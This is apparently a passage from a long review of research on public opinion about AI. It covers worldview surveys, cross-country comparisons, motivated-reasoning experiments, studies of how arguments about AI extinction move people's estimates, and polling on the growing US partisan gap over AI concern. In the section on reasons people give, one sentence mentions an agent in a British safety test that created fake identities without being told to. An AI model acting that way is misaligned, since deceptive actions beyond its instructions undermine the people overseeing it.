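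Flanders and Nungsari come closest to an answer. They used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries in 2024 and 2025 whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who gave an opinion, about 57% said it was good. The best predictor was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in every country. As with techno-scepticism in the 2021 survey, it is not very informative to learn that people who like technology like AI. The researchers argue, however, that the two opinions are distinct because AI raises its own questions about surveillance, work and delegated authority.

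To see whether broader values mattered, researchers sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and social positions, without using their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people within the same group. If values largely determined opinions of AI, we would expect some groups to be strongly for it and others strongly against. Other reasonable statistical settings would have placed many people in different groups, so the exact percentages matter less than the narrow range.

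The same value could also have different effects in different groups. Among secular moderates, people who relied less on religious authority had a better opinion of AI. There were signs of the reverse in a group of people who trusted institutions and joined civic organisations. In some groups, support for redistribution distinguished people who admired AI from those who were critical of it. However, this measure combined support for equality with support for state help, which mixes Kahan's two scales, so it cannot confirm or refute the finding about egalitarians.

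More specific attitudes seem to matter too. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed American adults about particular harms that AI might cause. Concern was associated with trust in science, with having used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, with gender, and with whether people favoured unrestricted innovation or the *precautionary principle*, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until it has good reason to think it safe. People can apply this principle to drugs or pesticides as well as to AI, so it may be a useful addition to the worldview scales. But AI could also have made some people more cautious about innovation in general. Similarly, using a chatbot may change how worried people are, or worried people may avoid chatbots.

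Conservatism may be a weaker guide to opinions on regulation than O'Shaughnessy's survey suggested. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that left–right ideology did not strongly predict the kind of regulation people preferred. Attitudes more closely related to the regulations were better predictors. People with an internationalist outlook preferred international rules to national ones, and people who expected AI to harm them personally more strongly preferred rules that put safety first.

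These findings should not be extended to views about loss of control or extinction. The question of whether AI will be good or bad for humanity covers every harm from job loss to extinction, and none of the six uses in the 2021 survey involved an AI system escaping human control. An egalitarian might want AI to decide who gets a loan and also fear that a much more capable system will kill everyone. Extinction threatens hierarchists and egalitarians alike, so the theory's prediction would depend on the proposed remedy. A legal halt to AI development would restrict industry, so proposing one should make individualists more doubtful that the danger is real, as proposals to limit emissions did with climate change.

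### Countries compared

Some researchers compare whole countries instead of people within one country. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 31 countries in which people in developed Western economies were significantly less positive about AI than people elsewhere. A study of 20 countries by Dong and co-authors found that fears of AI doctors, judges and managers also differ between cultures.

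Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China to rate possible developments in AI over the next decade. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants rated the developments +20 overall and the Germans −12. The Germans also saw more risk (18, against 4 for the Chinese participants) and less benefit (7 against 22). The researchers had expected Germans to be more critical, partly because German culture is more individualist and places more weight on privacy.

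The results are weak evidence about people in China and Germany generally. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and most participants had degrees. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so on average only 11 to 13 people from each country rated each one. Some of the results are strange, and a few careless answers could have produced either of the following. The Chinese participants rated AI destroying humanity as slightly less useless than AI supervising their private lives (−29 against −37), and the German participants rated AI increasing social justice as one of the riskiest developments.

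The study also did not measure individualism. Brauner and colleagues cite O'Shaughnessy's survey to suggest that individualism may make people in countries like Germany more cautious about AI, but that survey found that individualists were *more* supportive. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Twitter posts about ChatGPT, uses the same survey to predict that individualist cultures will be more positive. Neither inference is safe, because a pattern among Americans may not hold between countries.

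An invented example shows why. Suppose 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B are individualists. In A, where newspapers have reported several AI scandals, 50% of individualists and 40% of everyone else like AI. In B, where people associate AI with the country's fast economic growth, the figures are 80% and 70%. Individualists like AI more in both countries. But overall, 47% of people in A and 73% in B like AI, so a researcher who saw only the country averages would conclude that individualism makes people dislike it.

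Averages can also make opinions look far more orderly than they are. For a larger study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,100 Germans about the same 71 developments. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation between developments in how positively people rated them on average. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between individuals, so this figure does not mean that anyone could predict one person's opinion as accurately.

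In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) compared the answers of 7,855 people in ten European countries, surveyed in November 2019, with their country's score for *uncertainty avoidance*, which is how far people in a culture feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. The scores come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and ranged from 23 for Denmark to 93 for Poland. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to if AI caused a problem, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for an accident, but they were no more likely to worry about discrimination.

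This study gives everyone in a country the same score for dislike of uncertainty, such as 93 for all Poles, so it cannot show whether people who dislike uncertainty worry more about AI. Its 7,855 answers also provide much less information about culture than their number suggests, because they come from only ten countries. The researchers adjusted for each country's type of media system, which put the countries into five pairs, such as Italy and France. The estimated effect of culture therefore depends on differences within the pairs. Britain and Ireland have identical scores, which leaves essentially four comparisons between neighbouring countries that could differ in many other ways. The full model explained only about 2% of the variation in each worry.

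Political systems may matter as well as culture. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared average answers across 47 countries from a survey of 48,340 adults in late 2024 and early 2025. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. After adjustment for wealth, education, age and knowledge of AI, the difference was modest: a country five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the survey's scales. For trust in AI, the adjusted difference was no longer statistically significant.

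The researchers still found the pattern when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom could have affected them. Adjusting for individualism made little difference. But the fullest analysis has 47 countries and 11 variables, which leaves little data to separate democracy from everything that tends to go with it.

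Even if democracy is responsible, several kinds of reasoning could produce the same averages. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live under opaque governments get used to unexplained decisions, and so object less to opaque machines. Howell mentions the possibility that people with corrupt or inconsistent officials would rather have an algorithm decide, in which case they would welcome AI rather than be resigned to it. Some people in authoritarian states may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask individuals in each country how they see their officials and why they accept AI.

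Flanders and Nungsari's data show that patterns across countries can differ from patterns across individuals. Individuals who were optimistic about science and technology tended to think well of AI, but the group of countries with the most favourable average opinion of AI, which the researchers call religious and traditional, was not especially optimistic about science. Someone with only the country averages could easily have missed that optimism about science and technology was the survey's best predictor of opinions about AI.

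## Do people accept or reject evidence about AI to suit their existing views?

The most direct test so far of whether people who like AI also read evidence about it more favourably comes from Germany.

### The German experiments

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, adapted the kind of table Kahan had used for skin cream and gun bans. They ran two preregistered studies on German adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. The first study (1,692 participants) covered parking permits, and the second (2,464 participants) covered self-driving cars and forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend.

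In the first study, participants read about a survey of people who had applied for a parking permit. One version gave these results:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78.0% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83.1% |

As in Kahan's experiment, participants saw only the four counts and had to compare the shares, which here favour the AI. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. About half of all participants saw tables that compared "Municipality A" with "Municipality B" and did not mention AI, so their opinion of AI should have made no difference.

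Before seeing a table, everyone answered many questions about their hopes for AI (that it is useful or exciting) and their fears about it (that it makes errors or is sinister). They also said whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

Attitudes to AI did not affect how people read the neutral tables, but they strongly affected how people read tables that mentioned AI. In the parking study, compared with people who saw neutral labels, those whose attitude strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it, and those whose attitude strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For reoffending, an unwelcome result made people less accurate, but a welcome one did not make them significantly more accurate. These figures describe people at the ends of the attitude scale, so the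 typical participant was less biased.

Views on regulation mattered much less. They hardly affected answers about parking permits, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about the slight effect they found for cars. The effect was clear only for reoffending, where people were up to 15 points less accurate when the result did not suit their view of regulation. The researchers suggest that attitudes to AI matter more because they are emotional and related to personality and trust in other people. Political leaders had also said little about regulating AI, so people had no party line to defend.

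The way Hemesath and Tepe measured opinion may also explain the result. They had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers were not consistent with each other, so they used only one question, which measures an opinion less precisely than a long scale. The effects were larger when they used a different question, about whether each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves. Wanting regulation is also different from wanting AI to fail. Someone might want strict rules for self-driving cars because they expect the cars to work well and soon be everywhere. The correlation between wanting stricter regulation and having a negative attitude to AI was only 0.31.

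It is harder to say whether the bias was motivated. The attitude questions partly measure how well people expect AI to perform, so the identification problem arises here too. Guessing might also explain much of the result, since only 52% of answers in the parking study were correct. Suppose 40% of people cannot work out the answer from the table. When the labels are neutral, they guess, and half of them are right. When one row is about AI, they choose the answer they already believe. Accuracy then rises by 20 points when the correct answer matches their belief and falls by 20 when it doesn't. That is close to what the researchers found, but it would happen without anyone misreading the numbers to protect an opinion.

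The wording may have encouraged this. Participants had to say who they thought performed better, "based on this information", and someone who distrusted the information could reasonably have relied on experience instead. Hemesath and Tepe accept that people may treat such a table as a report they can doubt. They suggest repeating the experiment with different sources, such as an independent scientific body and a partisan think tank.

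Political beliefs can matter more when an AI system's finding is political. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 804 people in total. In one scenario, a reliable AI system detects that a loan manager is unusually likely to refuse mortgages to same-sex couples. In another, it detects that a judge is unusually likely to side with people who sue companies over pollution. Participants were more willing to act on the AI's finding, and judged the AI more trustworthy and fair, when the finding suited their politics. This held even after the researchers accounted for general attitudes to AI.

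Some of this is a difference in values, because a person who sees nothing wrong with the judge's record has little reason to want an investigation. The answers about trust are closer to a judgement of evidence, but someone who already thinks banks often discriminate against gay couples still has a fair reason to find the first report more believable.

### Do arguments about extinction change people's minds?

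AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is the most direct test of how people assess the claim that AI could kill everyone. It is an informal set of four polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a second estimate.

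In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points; across the polls, the starting estimate averaged 24%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

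In the first, much smaller poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and twenty-one people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. People were at least responding, if only slightly, to what they read.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, but participants may have been moving towards the experts' view rather than reacting against it. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and, as a reader of the post pointed out, many participants had started with a higher figure.

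In a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate, 79% of people reported being more concerned after looking at material about catastrophic risks from AI for an average of three minutes. This seems to show much more persuasion, but people can easily say they are "more concerned" to someone who has just shown them alarming material. AI Impacts used a harder test by comparing two separate estimates.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also compared estimates, from audience members surveyed before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI threatens to kill everyone. After he spoke, a moderator put counterarguments to him. The surveys asked how likely extinction or permanent loss of power is if companies develop AI unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both,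 the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People's first estimates did not significantly predict who changed their minds, but their familiarity with the subject did. If people were defending their existing views, those who began with low estimates should have been harder to persuade. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This is roughly what would happen if people reasoned fairly, since an argument should have less effect on someone who has already taken it into account.

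The evidence is weak, though. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so determined sceptics were probably rare. The survey had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the paper. With only 89 people, the survey could also have missed a moderate tendency for sceptics to resist.

### What it means if opposed groups move together

If people who disagree engage in strong motivated reasoning, the side that likes a report's conclusion should accept it, and the other side should dismiss it or become more certain that it is wrong. If both sides instead move in the same direction by similar amounts, the side that disliked the conclusion must have given the report some weight. The two sides may still disagree as much as before, but the report did not cause their disagreement.

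People who give the same evidence equal weight may not change their estimates by similar amounts in percentage points. Marta and Owen both tripled their odds in response to the same report, but his estimate rose by 25 points and hers by only 15. If hers had also risen by 25 points, from 10% to 35%, she would have multiplied her odds by almost five, giving the report more weight than he did. Researchers who compare groups that start far apart should therefore compare changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

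Even if AI enthusiasts and critics shift their views in the same direction and by the same amount after seeing evidence, they may share a motive for discounting it. Hardly anyone wants to believe that their children will die in a catastrophe. If both groups discount evidence of extinction risk for this reason, comparing them will not reveal the bias.

Few experiments on AI messages have reported the comparison needed to tell whether people accept or reject evidence to suit their existing views. The largest effects come from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group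 read neither. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

| Opinion, on a scale from −100 to +100 | Control group's average | Change after the positive message | Change after the negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

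People's beliefs about the facts changed far more than their views on regulation, perhaps because views on regulation also depend on what people think of government. Whether the message cited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference. The negative message also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general.

These are averages for the whole sample, so they do not show whether opposed groups changed their views by similar amounts. A rise of 20 points could mean that Democrats' and Republicans' scores both rose by 20, or that one party's rose by 40 and the other's did not change. Participants also answered immediately after reading, so some may have been repeating the text. The result does show that many people's beliefs about AI and the environment were not yet fixed.

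Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as biased algorithms, as some critics fear. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and headlines about catastrophe did not change that. People seem able to take a warning about one danger seriously without dismissing another.

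Campaigners have also run tests, mostly to find out what persuades people. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for stricter AI policy, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They showed respondents 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents rated messages about jobs most likely to make them act, followed by those about children, and rated messages about extinction least likely.

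This does not mean that people rejected the evidence for extinction risk. They had to choose between messages, and may have believed the one about extinction but chosen another because it felt more relevant to their lives or because a petition against extinction seemed pointless. According to the paper's summary, extinction came last in every demographic group, but the paper's results show it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper attributes the low ranking to people avoiding thoughts of death and struggling to grasp exponential growth. That explanation comes from research on other subjects, and the researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

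In the test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Theories of cultural worldview would predict something like this, since hierarchists may care more about threats to national security. But this difference in what people care about does not show that either side judged the evidence unfairly.

*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes a clearer sign of political resistance. An earlier round of tests told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Conservatives may have resisted the conclusion, or they may just have distrusted these three men. To find out which, researchers would have to attribute the same warning to someone conservatives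 trust, as Kahan did with the HPV vaccine. The participants supported all six of the policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people who reject the evidence may still support the policies.

### The reasons people give

Another approach is to ask people why they are unconvinced. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the new study, the researchers recruited 1,101 Americans online and sorted the written comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason. A comment could contain more than one.

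| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement is compatible with accepting the evidence about AI. A person can accept that AI might cause extinction and still think that climate change, which many of the comments mentioned, should come first. The statement combined a claim about danger with a claim about priorities, and people who disagreed may have objected only to the second.

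Some of those who expected people to stay in control thought that AI can do only what its programmers tell it to. This is a factual mistake that fits the deficit model well. No programmer told the agent in the British safety test to create fake identities. Other people, who commented in 2023 that AI was not a threat yet, may have been right, but that was never a good reason to ignore a future danger.

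Younger people were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43%, against 28% of older people). Many of them named climate change or another progressive cause, so they may have seen AI risk as a rival to a cause they identified with, or they may have cared more about climate change. Their comments don't show which, because a person who rejects a claim out of loyalty will also offer a reason, and may sincerely believe it. The researchers warn that such explanations can be rationalisations.

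### Does reasoning skill matter?

There is little evidence on whether better reasoners judge AI differently. Hemesath and Tepe did not measure numeracy, but they did record education. More educated participants were more likely to read the tables correctly, but the bias did not vary substantially with education or political ideology. This is mild evidence against the idea that skilled people are more biased about AI. However, education is a rough proxy for numeracy, and the researchers warn that their samples were too small for such comparisons.

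Surveys add only weak evidence. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults, Rethink Priorities found that people with no more than a high school education were slightly more likely to say they did not worry about AI at all. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites earlier research in which people with a strong need for firm answers had more negative attitudes to AI. That need is a preference and does not measure how well people reason. The finding also concerns general attitudes to AI, not estimates of any particular danger.

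Knowledge of AI is not consistently linked to either optimism or concern. Members of the public who know more about AI are often more optimistic, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts who knew more about safety research were more concerned. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard more about extinction risk did not give significantly higher or lower initial estimates than others. These studies measured different kinds of knowledge, and someone can be skilled at using a chatbot without having heard the argument that AI might escape human control.

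How people learn about AI may also matter. Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*, randomly assigned 132 Chinese undergraduates to spend six weeks learning about AI through a structured course, group discussion or their own research. The course made attitudes less extreme, and independent research made them more extreme. People who choose their own sources may find mostly what they already believe, as in the earlier example of Marta and Owen reading different newspapers. But the study was small, and it measured polarisation as the distance of each student's attitude from neutral, so it does not show that opposed groups moved apart.

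No known study measures cognitive reflection, numeracy or open-minded thinking and tests whether that skill changes how people of opposing worldviews or parties judge evidence about AI risk. The closest is the German work, which examined education and ideology separately.

A good experiment would take place in two sessions. In the first, American partisans would take tests of numeracy, reflection and open-minded thinking, estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, and predict whether a new safeguard for AI agents works. A week or more later, they would see a table of test results for the safeguard. The delay matters because, in the mask study, answering numeracy questions just beforehand seemed to remove political bias.

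The researchers would randomize whether the table showed that the safeguard worked or failed. They would tell half the participants that the parties disagree about making the safeguard compulsory, and the other half that both parties support making it compulsory. Everyone would then say what the table showed, earning a payment if they were right, and estimate the chance of losing control again. The first answer would show whether people misread the evidence, and the second whether they read it correctly but refused to learn from it.

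The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that partisans in the less numerate half are 15 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suits their party, and those in the more numerate half are 25 points more likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference, researchers would need about 3,100 people who had heard that the parties disagree and another 3,100 who had heard that they agree. By the same rough calculation, the larger of the two German studies could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about 16 points.

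If skilled people were more biased only when they thought the parties disagreed, group loyalty would be the most likely cause. If they were just as biased when both parties supported the safeguard, their existing expectations about it would be the more likely cause, and the researchers could check this against the predictions from the first session.

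## Has concern about AI split along party lines?

Supporters of the two main American parties now see AI differently, which is necessary for party loyalty to affect how they judge evidence about it. The gap is recent, and before 2025 it was reversed.

### How the parties changed places

Since 2021, the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

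| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The gap between the parties on this question was twice as large in 2021 as in 2026. Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties until 2023, then kept rising among Democrats and fell among Republicans. These later changes cancelled out, so the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

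Concern about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

The newest gap, 7 points, is real but small. It comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. If about half of them leaned towards each party, chance could have shifted the gap by roughly 4 points in either direction. By the same rough calculation, the change since 2025 is only just larger than chance could produce.

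The parties also switched places in their expectations about jobs, but only Democrats' views changed much. The share of Democrats who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%.

Other polls from the first half of 2026 also show Republicans viewing AI more favourably than Democrats do. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that in April, 53% of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Axios (2026) reported a Harris poll in May in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People don't remember their past opinions very well, so the Harris result is weaker evidence of change than Pew's repeated question.

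In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. Republicans were still the group most likely to trust businesses to do so.

### The gaps of autumn 2026

Pollsters found wider gaps in the autumn, when they asked more directly about danger. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the October poll in the Los Angeles Times, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

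That gap of more than 20 points may have appeared quickly. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls suggest that Republicans became much less worried about the pace of AI within five months, while Democrats became slightly more worried. But the polls came from different organisations with different samples, which could explain some of the change. To measure it properly, a pollster would need to ask the same kind of sample the same question again.

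On human extinction, the size of the gap depends on which answers one counts. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September and sorted them by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results:

| View of the risk that AI destroys humanity | Voters on the left | Voters on the right |
|---|---|---|
| It will almost certainly happen | 17% | 17% |
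| Significant risk | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate risk | 29% | 27% |

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, presented this as a fear that both sides share. That is right for the most alarmed answer, but when "significant" is also counted, the figures are 43% on the left and 34% on the right.

Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, looked at what voters wanted done about the danger and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same poll. Trump's voters were especially likely to want the United States to keep its lead over other countries, including China. Voters on the left preferred pausing AI development to reduce the risks over continuing it by 58% to 28%, and voters on the right by 44% to 40%. Many people on the right therefore see a danger but do not want to slow AI development.

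An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found a larger difference over extinction. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to extinction. The pollsters surveyed 2,545 adults but put several questions to only half of them. It is unclear whether opinion moved in the month between this poll and Politico's, because this one grouped people by party membership and asked about "high risk", while Politico's grouped them by past votes and asked about "significant risk".

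The gap also varies widely with the type of harm. In the same October poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. The gap was 13 points on people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans) and 30 points on economic inequality (66% and 36%).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment (58% to 37%) and personal privacy (74% to 65%). In the spring, 57% of each party expected AI to help medical research.

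The widest of these gaps are on inequality and the environment, which Democrats and Republicans were arguing about long before AI. A Democrat who expects data centres to damage the climate may be extending an existing concern about the climate to a new industry. Such concerns may also have influenced answers to a broader question in the October poll, where 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said that AI was bad for society.

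### What the parties still agree on

About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans were more likely to consider economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say this about limiting environmental harm.

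People readily agree that humans should control AI when the question mentions no drawback. Questions that do mention one have given mixed results. In a poll from July 2024, 75% of each party preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, according to Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few voters of either party would oppose. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, also favours caution. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports a better-balanced question from December 2025, which set careful development against rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters chose careful development, including majorities of every group Fox compared,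 though Republicans were more willing than Democrats to go fast.

Majorities in both parties said that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but the share was more than 20 points higher among Democrats. In the October poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said this. Annenberg's summer figures were 80% and 58%.

Opposition to data centres has grown in both parties. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap over regulation did not widen either, since Republicans moved slightly towards the Democratic position.

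Voters have not settled on one party to trust with AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Republicans are also divided over Trump's handling of AI. In the October poll, 80% of those who identified with his MAGA movement approved, but only 49% of other Republicans did.

### The evidence that AI is not a partisan issue

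Several groups of researchers looked for a partisan divide over AI and found little. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked national samples of US adults 13 questions about scientists, such as whether they are trustworthy, whether they cut corners and whether their work benefits the country. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5 and tested how well political ideology predicted it.

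| Scientists in question | Date | Difference between liberals and conservatives | Variation that ideology explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | November 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Scientists in general | February 2024 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Scientists in general | February 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI scientists | February 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI scientists | February 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

People thought worse of AI scientists than of other scientists, mainly because they expected AI research to have unintended consequences. Politics had little to do with this, and people's media habits predicted little about their views of AI. Walter and colleagues concluded that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least yet".

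In an April 2025 survey of Americans, University of Massachusetts Amherst political scientists Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Strict government regulation of AI had the support of 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and the researchers describe the parties as agreeing on regulation. That summer, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill.

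In the most recent of these studies, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". The study was published in June 2026, but its data come from October 2025, when 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. The shares who expected AI to be at least somewhat beneficial were also almost the same, at 75.6% of Republicans and 75.5% of Democrats according to the study's table. The summary instead gives 84.2% and 74.1%, but the 84.2% matches a Republican figure for risk, so it is probably a copying error.

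### Why the older and newer results differ

The dates explain much of the difference. In early 2024 Republicans were still clearly more concerned than Democrats, and by mid-2025 the parties were level. Walter's results moved the same way. Conservatives had the lower opinion of AI scientists, but the gap shrank by almost half in a year. A survey taken while two groups are changing places will find them close together, even if they are moving in opposite directions. The 2025 surveys were accurate but a poor basis for predicting that AI would stay out of party politics.

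The questions also differed. Walter and colleagues measured opinions about scientists, which could stay the same while opinions about AI itself divide. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI might trust AI scientists less for building it or more for warning about it. Pew asked how people feel about AI in daily life, which brings to mind chatbots and customer service more readily than a catastrophe.

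Republicans and Democrats can be about equally worried about AI and still answer differently when a question mentions the government. Their concern was almost equal in 2025, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Those answers probably reflect views of the Trump administration and the EU more than views of AI.

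Researchers also use different standards for what counts as a divide. The Massachusetts survey found a 12-point gap between the parties on strict regulation, larger than the gap in concern that Pew reported as new in 2026. Eichen and colleagues discounted the Massachusetts gap partly because party made no significant difference once they adjusted for race, income, age, ideology and other traits. But ideology and party are closely related. If liberals want regulation and most liberals are Democrats, adjusting for ideology will hide much of a real difference between the parties.

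Some early agreement may also have come from questions that were easy to say yes to. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July 2023, three in four people in each party believed AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race. A person can believe that and still think the chance is tiny. Polls that ask people to rate the risk leave more room for the parties to differ.

### How the gap compares with climate change

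The partisan divide over AI is still much smaller than the one over climate change. The last column of the next table gives a rough calculation of the share of the variation in each answer that party accounts for. The calculation assumes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and leaves out independents.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
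| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | 49% | 7 | 0.5% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 | 3% |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 | 6% |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change (Pew, 2026) | 75% | 21% | 54 | 29% |
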